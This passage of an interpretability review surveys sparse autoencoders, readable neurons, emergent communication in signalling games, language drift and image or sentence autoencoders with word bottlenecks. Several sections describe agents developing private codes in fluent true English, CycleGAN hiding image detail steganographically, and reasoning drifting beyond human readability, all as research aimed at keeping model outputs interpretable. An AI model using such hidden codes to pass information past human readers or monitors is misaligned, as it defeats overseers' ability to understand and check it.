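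Korznikov and colleagues randomized the SAE instead of the model. They froze either the dictionary directions or the encoder at random values. In a "soft-frozen" version, they let the directions move only a limited distance from their random starting points. They applied these SAEs to the open models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B.

| Test | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
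| Score of the written explanations | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Single entries as detectors of known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Precise edits to the model's knowledge | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The partly random directions in the soft-frozen SAEs could still learn quite a lot. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, but a direction of length one can do that and still have a learned component of length 0.6. These SAEs also had trained encoders. The results therefore show that an SAE can earn nearly full marks on all four tests without being free to find the model's own directions, but they don't show that trained SAEs have learned nothing.

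The features an SAE learns also depend on the random seed used in training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their seed. With a dictionary of 131,000 entries on one part of Llama 3 8B, the SAEs shared only 30% of their features. TopK, the design that did best on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, was less consistent across seeds than the older design with the activity penalty. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up the activations in a practically useful way, but that people shouldn't treat its entries as a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses. Agreement with an SAE's features therefore adds only limited credibility to an NLA's explanations.

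### The return to neurons

By 2026, some researchers suspected that the field had given up on neurons too early. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined transcoders, relatives of the SAE that approximate an MLP block with a sparse code, and concluded that many of their features are "neurons in disguise". In October, Cammarata argued much more broadly in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can understand most neurons directly. Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, had earlier helped establish the view that neurons are tangled.

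Part of the essay's evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier. One of its neurons became the standard example of polysemanticity because it responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to Cammarata, the neuron detects a V shape that both share. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the network's last layer were easy to interpret. This is weak evidence about reconstruction, because an image classifier learns from labels that people wrote. Human categories are therefore part of its objective, and its last layer is where one would most expect to find them.

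A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and Cammarata calls each sign a pole. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its loosest measure. The models and tests were different, so these figures aren't directly comparable. Counting poles also makes neurons look easier to interpret, because a neuron with two unrelated jobs counts as two single-job poles if each job has its own sign.

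Whether a neuron has a single job depends on what counts as one. Cammarata describes a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who watched it develop would see one job, but someone who saw only the first and last stages would probably see two. Another neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and steam engines. People are good at finding connections like these, so a useful check would be to mix examples from different neurons and count how often raters still find a single job. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on such thresholds and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

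The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests more specific claims on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its neurons into groups called experts and uses a router to choose a few experts for each token. When the team set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' neuron outputs to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single important role or one that far outweighed the others. A neuron for "Colorado", for example, had a rare second role for "Tornado". The team also included baselines built from random directions, a kind of control on which SAEs had done badly.

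AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given only a neuron's description, a language model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, but the comparison passages were random text. A vague description such as "American places" would do well at separating passages about Colorado from random text, so this result doesn't establish that the descriptions are precise.

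The other tests were harder. When the team switched a neuron off and substituted values simulated from its description, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage, at least where the neuron fired strongly. The descriptions also let a model write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text did. This is hard to explain if the descriptions just list things that happened to appear together in the examples.

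### How much of a model readable neurons explain

A model could have readable neurons and still use too many of them for a person to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, again allowing the loss to rise by 2.9%. The share of neurons a model needed fell with size, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every neuron had an accurate label, nobody could read 286,000 labels to find out why the model produced one token.

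The same study found that Goodfire's 7.8% figure leaves out an expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the apparent tidiness came from the router, which sends similar tokens to the same expert. The group had not yet checked whether this happens in the model Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

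Other critics question whether explaining neurons amounts to understanding a model. The news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) quotes Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Hilton and Cammarata could both be roughly right, since labelling each part does not explain how the parts work together. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, adds that people wanted interpretability largely to anticipate unexpected behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Average loss over ordinary text could hide weak outputs that matter a great deal on rare inputs.

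Part of the disagreement disappears when researchers look at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires on a question about a password-cracking tool and on a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic because these inputs seem unrelated, but both times it pushes the model toward the word "John", as in John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. An automatic description based on when the neuron fires does not mention "John".

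Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Neurons could still fire on many unrelated inputs, so this doesn't show that the older descriptions were right. They also found that facts are spread across many neurons, since making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many of them, though the neurons involved were generally related to that fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they tried using neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

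Training on next-token prediction alone does not guarantee readable neurons, because two models can perform equally well at it and differ greatly in how readable their neurons are. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compared an ordinary transformer with one that predicted text equally well but allowed only a few neurons to be active at a time. A language model described 100 neurons from the sparse version and used the descriptions to tell passages that activated them from passages that didn't. It was right 86.6% of the time, a relative improvement of 43% over the ordinary version. This implies an accuracy of about 61% for the ordinary version, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The sparse version had neurons for planning verbs, loud noises and the moral at the end of a story.

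Even if neurons were readable, the residual stream would still need explaining. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that superposition probably occurs in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because compression is much more necessary in the stream and superposition everywhere would create too much noise. An NLA describes an activation taken from this stream, where the outputs of many neurons have been summed.

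## Agents that develop their own code

For years before NLAs, researchers in emergent communication studied pairs of networks, which they call agents, that learned to write and read messages together. Most started without any language. Many of the experiments are versions of a game that David Lewis, the philosopher behind the recoding argument, introduced in 1969.

### One round of a signalling game

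In a Lewis signalling game, a sender sees an object and sends a message made of symbols that mean nothing at first. A receiver sees the message but doesn't know which object the sender saw. In the reconstruction version the receiver has to rebuild the object, and in the discrimination version it has to pick the object out of a set of candidates. Both agents get the same reward.

Suppose there are four objects (a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square) and each message is two symbols, each either A or B.

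1. The sender sees the blue circle. Its weights are still random, and it happens to send AB.
2. The receiver's weights are random too, so it gives each object a probability of 0.25. The log loss is −log₂ 0.25, or 2 bits.
3. Training adjusts the receiver so that AB makes "blue circle" more probable. It also makes the sender more likely to repeat messages that led to a lower loss than usual.
4. The next time AB stands for the blue circle, the receiver gives that answer a probability of 0.5, and the loss is 1 bit.

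After many rounds, each object has its own message and the loss is close to zero. The agents can match four messages to four objects in 24 ways, all with equally low loss. In 8 of these, one symbol stands for the colour and the other for the shape. Researchers call this kind of code compositional, because anyone who knows what the symbols mean can work out a message they have never seen. In the other 16, at least one symbol depends on both colour and shape.

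The share of possible codes that are compositional shrinks sharply as the number of objects grows. For example, if 64 objects differ in three properties with four values each, and messages consist of three symbols from an alphabet of four, only 82,944 of the roughly 10⁸⁹ possible codes are compositional in this sense. If training picked a working code at random, it would almost never pick a compositional one.

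### Codes that worked without resembling language

By 2017, several groups had reported that agents developed codes people could interpret. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) argued that this happened only under special restrictions. Their 64 objects covered every combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles, such as dotted or filled. One agent saw an object, and the other had to find out two of its properties by asking. Both agents sent one symbol per round, for two rounds. The team trained the agents on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest.

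| Question symbols | Answer symbols | Answering agent remembers the first round | Both properties right on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 74.4% |

The agents were right every time on the training objects in all three versions. With 64 symbols, the answering agent mostly ignored the questions and used its two symbols as a code for the whole object. Both "14, 31" and "40, 1" stood for the same filled red triangle. With three question symbols and twelve answer symbols, the agents had exactly enough for one symbol per property and one per value, but they still used the same symbol differently in different rounds. Symbols had stable meanings only in the last version, where the questioning agent used Y to ask for the shape and X to ask for the colour, and the answer 1 to X always meant blue.

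The last step reduced the vocabulary and removed the memory at the same time, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes. The test was also small, apparently 78 questions about 13 objects.

Other games used photographs. *How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018) tested whether the symbols in such games name what the photographs show. The sender and receiver saw two photographs of different kinds of thing, and the sender used one of 100 symbols to indicate one of them. An image classifier processed the photographs first, so information about what they showed was readily available to the agents. After training, the pair was right 100% of the time on new photographs and 95% of the time when the researchers replaced the photographs with random noise, where guessing would give 50%.

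In a harder version, the agents saw different photographs of the same two kinds of thing, which should have discouraged them from using incidental details. These agents still succeeded on noise 87% of the time. When the researchers swapped which of two noise inputs was the target, the sender's most probable symbol changed in over 99% of cases. The sender therefore seems to have used its symbols to compare the two inputs, for example by which had more of a certain low-level property. Two photographs of avocados had very similar classifier outputs (0.82 on a scale from −1 to 1) but dissimilar representations inside the sender (−0.27).

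The discrimination objective probably explains much of this. In *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024) proved that the best codes for reconstruction give similar inputs the same message, while the best codes for discrimination need not. Suppose the inputs are the numbers 0, 1, 10 and 11 and there are only two messages. If one message covers 0 and 1 and the other covers 10 and 11, the receiver's best answers are 0.5 and 10.5, with an average squared error of 0.25. If the sender pairs 0 with 10 and 1 with 11 instead, the best answers are 5 and 6, and the error rises to 25. But the two codes are equally good when the receiver only has to tell the target from one randomly drawn alternative, because under either code the alternative shares the target's message half the time and the receiver has to guess.

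In the team's experiment with pictures of coloured shapes, agents trained to discriminate picked the right image out of 41 candidates 62% of the time, compared with 32% for agents trained to reconstruct. But the reconstruction agents had a more orderly code. Its topographic similarity, the correlation between the similarity of two inputs and the similarity of their messages, was 0.34, compared with 0.09 for the discrimination agents. On handwritten digits, the two kinds of agent had about the same topographic similarity.

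Denamganaï points out that NLA training is a reconstruction game, so this result is mildly encouraging for NLAs. But activations that are close together may not be similar in ways people care about.

Reconstruction also doesn't make a code economical in the way human languages are. Frequent words tend to be short in every human language that researchers have examined. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) gave a sender 1,000 inputs whose frequencies fell off steeply, as word frequencies do, and allowed messages of up to 30 symbols. The most frequent inputs received the longest messages. With an alphabet of 40 symbols, the frequency-weighted average length was 29.4 symbols. The same average for the 1,000 most common English words was 3.7 letters.

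The team traced the long messages to the receiver. Untrained senders had no preference for long messages, but untrained receivers could tell long messages apart more easily than short ones, and nothing penalized the sender for extra symbols. When the researchers added a penalty for length, the average fell to 7.2 and frequent inputs got shorter messages, although fewer training runs succeeded. Untrained receivers also had trouble telling human words apart, so networks of this type would be unlikely to develop anything like English without some other pressure to do so.

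### The information loss and the co-adaptation loss

The receiver's influence on the code appears directly in the mathematics of the game. Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, showed that the training loss of a reconstruction game is the sum of two parts:

loss = H(object | message) + average KL(best possible receiver ‖ actual receiver)

The information loss, H, is the uncertainty about the object that would remain even if the receiver decoded the sender's messages optimally. The co-adaptation loss is the extra loss that arises because the actual receiver decodes them differently.

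Suppose four objects are equally common and the sender uses AA for both red ones and BB for both blue ones. The best receiver gives each red object a probability of 0.5 after AA, so the information loss is 1 bit. If the actual receiver gives the two red objects probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, and does the same for the blue ones, its average log loss is 1.21 bits. The additional 0.21 bits are the co-adaptation loss. The receiver can reduce this loss by learning the code better, and the sender can reduce it by using messages that the receiver already interprets correctly.

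Rita and colleagues trained agents on 4,000 of a million possible objects, which had six properties with ten possible values each. The information loss soon fell to about zero on both training and new objects. The co-adaptation loss kept falling on the training objects but rose on the new ones. The agents had overfitted to each other, and their agreement on how to read messages about training objects did not extend to new ones.

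To prevent this, the team replaced the receiver with an untrained one after every update to the sender, and trained each replacement until it stopped improving on held-out objects. A separate receiver, used to test the sender's code, recovered 95% of the properties of new objects, compared with 58% after ordinary training. Topographic similarity rose from 0.22 to 0.39. In discrimination games with photographs, replacing the receiver also improved performance on unfamiliar images, but did not raise topographic similarity.

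Neither part of the loss involves a human reader, so the recoding argument applies to both.

### Which pressures gave codes more structure

Introducing new partners has some of the clearest support among the pressures researchers have tried, at least for simple objects. A new receiver shares no special agreements with the sender, so the sender does better with a code that a newcomer can learn quickly. Ordinary measures against overfitting in the receiver also helped, but less. The best combination in Rita and colleagues' experiment reached 87% on new objects and a topographic similarity of 0.30.

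Population turnover probably works for a similar reason. Rita and colleagues cite earlier experiments with newborn agents, and others in which agents learned at different speeds, to support the idea that codes become more structured when agents have to learn them. They also note that successful strategies do not spread naturally through populations of agents, so adding agents alone may not be enough.

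In Kottur and colleagues' game, limits on memory and vocabulary helped by preventing the agents from giving each object its own serial number. Limits can also be too strict. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) cites earlier work in which compositional codes appeared only within a middle range of capacity. A channel that was too narrow couldn't carry such codes, and agents with too much capacity could memorize a separate message for everything.

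The case for noise is weaker. Several groups have added it to messages to encourage unambiguous codes, but Rita and colleagues obtained compositional codes without it. Pressure on length has a more specific effect. Chaabouni and colleagues penalized message length, and *Lewis's Signaling Game as beta-VAE For Natural Word Lengths and Segments* (2023) later recast the game as a β-VAE, the image autoencoder with an adjustable KL penalty, to obtain more natural word lengths and word boundaries.

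These pressures can give a code some of the structure of human language, but not its vocabulary. Even in Kottur and colleagues' most orderly code, a person needed a table to learn that the symbol X was a request for the colour.

### Language drift

Starting with agents that already use English does not always solve this problem. If the reward then depends only on success at a task, the words can gradually lose their ordinary meanings, which researchers call language drift.

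Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, measured this with two translation networks. The first translated French captions into English, and the second translated that English into German. They rewarded the first network according to the probability the second gave to the correct German caption, and trained the second to translate whatever English it received. They scored both translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

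| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on the captions | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Only the English-to-German network trained | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both trained, task reward only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Added reward for probable English | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Added reward for probable English that matches the picture | 23.7 | 27.9 |

With the task reward alone, the English filled up with repetitions such as "table table table". In one run, the word "punk" came to mean "child" and appeared in 15 of 35 captions about children. The German was often still correct, because the second network had learned the new usage.

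Training only the second network produced about three quarters of the improvement in German, so most of that improvement did not depend on drift. The extra rewards improved both the English and the German. Fluency alone was not enough to preserve meaning, because a message can be good English and still be unrelated to the caption. This is why the reward for matching the picture helped.

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, tested whether people could understand agents' messages. A sender described one of two similar cartoon scenes, and either its partner agent or a human had to pick the right one. Agents that had started without English succeeded 98% of the time with each other, but humans who read their messages did no better than chance. When the sender was an ordinary captioning network that had never played the game, humans picked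 the right scene 78% of the time. Training that network on the game's reward reduced this to 62%, or to 69% with a KL penalty.

Humans were right most often, 86% of the time, when the captioning network was kept frozen. The network produced 20 candidate captions, and the game's reward trained only a separate component that chose among them. For the sender with the KL penalty, replacing the partner with a fixed receiver trained beforehand on human captions raised the score with humans from 69% to 75%.

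The networks' use of language drifted, though more subtly, even when the sender could only choose among true captions that people had written. Training more parts of both networks raised the partner's success from 88% to 96%, while human success fell from 92% to 88%. In one case the sender chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. A human could only guess, but the partner picked the right scene, perhaps because the two networks had come to use the sentence to indicate a yellow hat or a darker picture. Researchers have since looked in NLAs for similar private codes written in fluent, true English.

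Other remedies return to human text during training. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) started with a network trained on human data, then alternated between training on the task and training one network to imitate another. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, found that this method led the model to assign lower probability to human text. The main alternative, training on human text and the task at the same time, tended to collapse late in training. The researchers combined the two methods to reduce both problems.

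### Language models as agents

Today's language models know far more English than these earlier agents and don't readily abandon it in a signalling game. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) had four models, including OpenAI's older GPT-4o, describe one of ten images to a partner. The models received instructions but no additional training. Under ordinary instructions, they invented words almost only when descriptions were limited to one word. A person can interpret some of GPT-4o's inventions, such as "Surfdog", but not others, such as "Zylo". When the researchers asked for a concise new language, GPT-4o invented words at every length. With descriptions of about ten characters, its partner identified 89% of flags, compared with 79% for ordinary English. Partners that didn't know about the new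 language did markedly worse.

People who play such games repeatedly soon shorten their descriptions and settle on expressions that depend on their shared history. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) found that GPT-5 agents succeeded without doing this. It cites evidence that models form such conventions only when training explicitly rewards brevity as well as success.

Reward for results alone can still cause drift. Developers now train many models to write out their reasoning before answering, and reward them only if the answer is correct. The model is both sender and receiver, because it reads its own reasoning when it produces the answer. Sullivan and Koller (2026) proved in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that this reward does not limit how far the reasoning may move from human language, whereas supervised training on example texts does. Like the recoding argument,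 the proof shows that the objective permits drift, not that training will produce it.

In their experiments, drift was greater under reward training than under supervised training when the task was new to the model and it couldn't rely on reasoning it had already learned. Separate runs with the same starting model and data also drifted in different ways, so a model from one run may be poor at interpreting the reasoning from another.

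Sullivan and Koller also proved that any limit on drift limits the reward a model can reach, and concluded that keeping reasoning readable may require giving up some performance. The theorem doesn't fully support this conclusion, because their measure of drift covers the answers as well as the reasoning. A model that reasoned in perfect English and became completely certain of the right answer would have infinite drift by this measure, because human answers vary. They acknowledge that the drift in the proof can come entirely from the answers, but argue that changing how answers follow from reasoning changes what the reasoning means.

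The practical evidence is mixed on whether training for readability reduces performance. Sullivan and Koller cite the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. Penalizing this made the reasoning more readable but reduced performance. In Lee and colleagues' translation game, however, rewards for good English improved performance.

Some developers try to fix the meanings of words directly. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) tests whether agents apply a term to the same events and lets them rely only on terms that pass. This cut disagreement between fine-tuned language models by 51%, but agents could presumably pass such a test with a shared meaning that no person would recognize. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), some systems now pass internal states between models instead of words, which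 is faster but leaves a human observer with nothing to read.

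## Autoencoders that pass images or sentences through words

The agents in most signalling games have to invent meanings for their symbols. Between 2016 and 2023, several groups built autoencoders that used real words as the bottleneck, years before anyone tried this with activations. Some compressed a sentence into a shorter one and rebuilt the original from it, while others turned a photograph into words and rebuilt the photograph from them.

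### Training through a choice of words

In *Language as a Latent Variable* (Miao and Blunsom, 2016), a compressor writes a short version of a news article's opening sentence, and a decoder predicts the original sentence from it. Given a sentence about a soldier killed by a stray bullet, the system produced "swedish un soldier killed in bosnia".

Words make such a system hard to train. A network normally learns by calculating how a slight change to each weight would affect the loss. A slight change to the weights slightly changes a code made of numbers, but it usually doesn't change a code made of a word, so the loss stays the same and the calculation doesn't show how to adjust the weights.

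Miao and Blunsom's solution was REINFORCE, a form of trial and error. The compressor samples a short sentence, and the decoder's loss determines its score. If the score is better than expected, training makes every word in the short sentence more probable. This signal is noisy because a useless word gets the same credit as the useful words around it. To reduce the noise, Miao and Blunsom restricted the compressor to copying words from the source sentence, so it usually chose among 20 to 50 words at each step instead of a vocabulary of about 69,000.

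They also trained the compressor on real headlines, using at least 500,000 of them in every reported experiment. They noted that without such guidance the code "could encode almost anything". So we can't tell from their results whether reconstruction would have produced readable summaries without examples.

In *SEQ^3*, Baziotis, Androutsopoulos and colleagues (2019) trained a similar system without headlines or REINFORCE. They used the straight-through Gumbel-softmax, which calculates the weight changes from a blend of words.

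1. The method adds random noise to each score, for example 0.1 and 0.7. The totals are 1.1 and 1.5, so "stopped" wins.
2. The decoder receives only the word "stopped" and tries to rebuild the sentence.
3. To adjust the weights, the method calculates as if the decoder had received a blend of 69% "stopped" and 31% "foiled". The blend changes smoothly with the scores, so the calculation indicates which way to move each of them.

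The weight changes are slightly wrong, because the decoder never received the blend, but the method works well in practice.

### What the language-model prior adds

Both sentence systems also had a language-model prior, which is a KL penalty like the one in NLA training but measured against a language model trained beforehand on news sentences.

A strong prior can interfere with reconstruction. Miao and Blunsom found that theirs favoured short sentences. If the summary contains too little information, the decoder learns to ignore it and predict each word of the original from the words before it. They therefore reduced the prior's weight to a tenth of its normal value. Baziotis and colleagues used the same weight, and also hid half of the preceding words from the decoder so that it had to rely on the summary.

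Their system, SEQ3, had two further penalties. One controlled the summary's length. The other, the topic loss, compared the average word vector of the summary with that of the source, giving more weight to rare words in the source. The team removed the prior and the topic loss in turn and scored the summaries by their overlap with journalists' headlines, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Version | Overlap in single words | Overlap in word pairs |
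|---|---|---|
| Full system | 25.39 | 8.21 |
| Without the language-model prior | 24.48 | 6.68 |
| Without the topic loss | 3.89 | 0.10 |
| First eight words of the source | 21.86 | 7.66 |

Removing the prior reduced word-pair overlap by 19% but single-word overlap by only 4%, so the prior seems to have helped mainly with word order. Without the topic loss, training failed altogether, even though the system still had its reconstruction loss and its prior. The topic loss also limits the recoding argument, because writing "taxes" for "pirates" would normally move the summary's average word vector away from the source's.

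Overlap with a headline measures readability only indirectly, and the sample summaries varied in quality. One was "the american sailors who foiled somali pirates flew home after crew hijacked", which is clumsy but mostly supported. Another began well, with a football manager's resignation, but ended with the meaningless phrase "on knocked round".

Training for reconstruction alone does little to encourage complete sentences. Komatsuzaki (2018), in *Extractive Summary as Discrete Latent Variables*, found that a few words taken from a text were a much better code for it than the learned symbols of standard discrete autoencoders. Choosing the most distinctive words, or those that a language model predicted least well, worked best. A decoder can usually fill in "the" and "of", so a code with limited space does better without them. If nobody needs to read the code, it doesn't have to consist of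 words at all. *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders* (2026) stores a text as a grid of numbers, 256 by 640 in one version.

### Words that only a language model could use

The input to a sentence autoencoder already contains suitable words for the code, but an image autoencoder has to learn which words go with which images. Liu, Yan and Abbeel (2023) tried to do this without captions in *Language Quantized AutoEncoders*.

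The LQAE system adapts an autoencoder that has a codebook, a fixed-size list of vectors. The encoder divides an image into 256 patches, produces a vector for each, and replaces each vector with the nearest entry in the codebook. Such an autoencoder normally learns its codebook, but LQAE uses the word vectors of RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in missing words. Every patch therefore becomes a word or part of a word. LQAE hides about half of these, a frozen copy of RoBERTa processes the sequence, and the decoder rebuilds the image from RoBERTa's output.

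The loss had three parts:

squared error of the image + 0.005 × distance from the encoder's vectors to the chosen word vectors + 0.001 × RoBERTa's loss on the hidden words

RoBERTa and its word vectors stayed fixed. The image encoder and decoder learned together, using images from the ImageNet collection.

The resulting text was unreadable. The text for one image included "Bradley Burton cop Moore OiltyMichelle Trevor". Liu and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the method prevents the text for a picture of a dog from describing a river.

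Yet GPT-3.5, a text-only model, could learn to classify images from these codes. With five labelled examples of each class, it named the right one of two classes 69.8% of the time (chance is 50%) and the right one of five 36.5% of the time (chance is 20%). When the team arbitrarily assigned RoBERTa's words to codes from an ordinary codebook autoencoder, average accuracy with five classes fell from 29% to zero, so LQAE's choice of words was not arbitrary. RoBERTa gives related words similar vectors, so similar patches probably received related words, and GPT-3.5 could use this pattern even though the words didn't name anything in the picture.

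The fluency term contributed very little. Without it, average accuracy with five classes was 28.5%, and increasing its weight a thousandfold reduced accuracy to 20.9%. These figures measure how useful the text was to GPT-3.5, so they don't show whether the larger weight made it more readable.

### A decoder that already understood captions

Later that year, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *De-Diffusion Makes Text a Strong Cross-Modal Interface* that LQAE's text was a cipher because its encoder and decoder had been trained together. For their own decoder, they used a text-to-image model already trained on captioned pictures from the web, and they kept it frozen.

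De-Diffusion's encoder combines a frozen image network, which extracts visual features, with a small trainable network that turns these into 75 tokens using the Gumbel-softmax method. The text-to-image model receives the tokens and a copy of the image with random noise added, and removes the noise. A better description of the image makes this easier. The only loss is the error in removing the noise, and training used no captions or language-model prior.

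Wei and colleagues call the output a "scrambled caption". The caption for a picture of a sleeping dog included "white creamy labrador retriever lying lying resting" and, later, "left bicycle bicycle left crowded street". A person can work out much of the scene from this, although the grammar is poor and some tokens are nonsense.

Language models could also use De-Diffusion's descriptions. PaLM 2-L, which saw only text, scored 65.2% on questions about photographs when it read them, 63.1% when it read captions written by people, and 43.4% with no description. On questions that also required outside knowledge, it scored slightly higher with the human captions, 59.0% compared with 57.0%. The human captions were much shorter, so the first result isn't evidence that De-Diffusion describes a scene better than a person could in 75 tokens.

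The text worked with other image generators too. Wei and colleagues gave it to Stable Diffusion and compared the generated pictures with the originals using FID, a measure of how much two collections of images differ. De-Diffusion's text scored 6.43 and human captions scored 8.08, where lower is better. FID doesn't check that each picture matches its own original. But Stable Diffusion hadn't trained with the encoder, so a private code would have been of little use to it.

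Even with a frozen decoder, some of the text was false. The description of a photograph of someone with a teddy bear contained both "tallinn" and "salzburg", cities in different countries. Perhaps each name makes the image model produce a certain kind of street or light. If so, training for reconstruction would favor the name whether or not the photograph was taken there. The description of the sleeping dog included "milan", which ChatGPT-3.5 treated as the location, telling its user about a bustling street in Milan.

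The encoder may also have begun to rely on quirks of its own decoder. When Wei and colleagues increased the trainable part from five layers to nine, a language model's accuracy at classifying images from the text fell from 97.0% to 93.1%. They suggest that too many layers could overfit to the particular image model used as the decoder.

### Hidden detail in CycleGAN's maps

A code can look normal and still contain information that nobody notices. CycleGAN, an image translation system, trains two generators together, one that turns aerial photographs into street maps and one that turns the maps back into photographs. The loss rewards both accurate reconstruction and maps that a third network, the discriminator, can't distinguish from real ones.

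Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) noticed in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* that a photograph rebuilt from a map had black dots on a white roof, although the map showed only solid grey there. They ran several tests to find out why.

- They increased the contrast within small areas of the map. This brought out a fine pattern in regions that had looked empty, which real maps lacked.
- They added noise to the map. Fine-grained noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too faint to see, changed the rebuilt photograph almost as much as stronger noise did. Noise that varied smoothly across the map had little effect. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, ruined the reconstruction.
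- They pasted a tree into a photograph at two different places and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, the second generator produced a photograph with both trees.

Together, these tests are strong evidence that the first generator stored most of the photograph's detail in faint variations between pixels. It had to store the detail somewhere, because many different photographs correspond to the same map. The two generators had also adapted to each other. As training went on, smaller and smaller changes to a map could make the second generator produce a chosen photograph.

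The discriminator had the same role as a language-model prior. It kept the maps realistic but did not keep hidden information out of them. Text has no faint pixels, but a choice between two synonyms or two true statements could also hide information. "Mike has a hat" in the cartoon game may have been an example.

### Newer captioners trained by reconstruction

Recent systems start with models that already write good captions. In *CycleCap* (Krestenitis, Tzelepis and colleagues, 2026), the closest successor to De-Diffusion, a captioning model wrote eight descriptions of each photograph. A frozen image generator drew a picture from each description, and training favoured the descriptions whose pictures most resembled the original. A KL penalty kept the captioner close to its starting point. The captioner's instructions also asked for a detailed and accurate caption from which an image generator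 could recreate the picture.

The captions were already fluent before training, and training for reconstruction made them slightly more accurate. In one test, a language model answers yes-or-no questions about a picture using only its caption. The score of the largest captioner, Qwen2-VL-7B, rose from 74.2 to 76.4 on this test and from 3.85 to 4.02 out of 6 on a separate test for made-up content.

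These gains depended on how the team compared the pictures. They trained a smaller captioner with three similarity measures and the same image generator.

| Measure of similarity | Questions answered from the caption (0–100) | Freedom from made-up content (0–6) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 69.7 | 3.63 |
| LPIPS (mainly structure) | 64.1 | 3.49 |
| CLIP (mainly meaning) | 71.2 | 3.94 |
| DreamSim (both) | 72.1 | 3.71 |

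When trained with LPIPS, the captioner did worse on both tests, even though its decoder was frozen and its training included a KL penalty. A reconstruction objective can evidently make descriptions worse if it measures the wrong kind of similarity. Training also made the sample captions longer, and some of the extra text described nothing an image generator could draw. For example, a caption for an underwater photograph ended with the remark that the snorkeller "adds a human element to the scene".

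*Unified Multimodal Models as Auto-Encoders* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to models that can both describe and generate images. Their captions also got longer during training. Four language models acting as judges chose the trained model's captions over the original model's 76% of the time on average, though the rate for individual judges ranged from 63% to 99%. The trained model was also much better at spotting small objects but worse at reading text in images.

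In most of their experiments, Yan and colleagues gave the image generator numbers computed from the language model's internal state at the end of the caption, rather than the caption's words. These numbers could include information that isn't in the words, so good reconstruction is weaker evidence about the caption itself.

### How well frozen decoders and language priors explain the results

The systems differ in whether the decoder was frozen and in whether anything pushed the code toward natural-looking output.

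| System | Decoder | Pressure toward natural output | What the code was like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and Blunsom | Trained with the compressor | Language model, real headlines | Mostly readable headlines |
| SEQ3 | Trained with the compressor | Language model | Relevant words, uneven grammar |
| LQAE | Trained with the encoder | Very weak (RoBERTa) | Unreadable |
| De-Diffusion | Frozen | None | Relevant words, little grammar |
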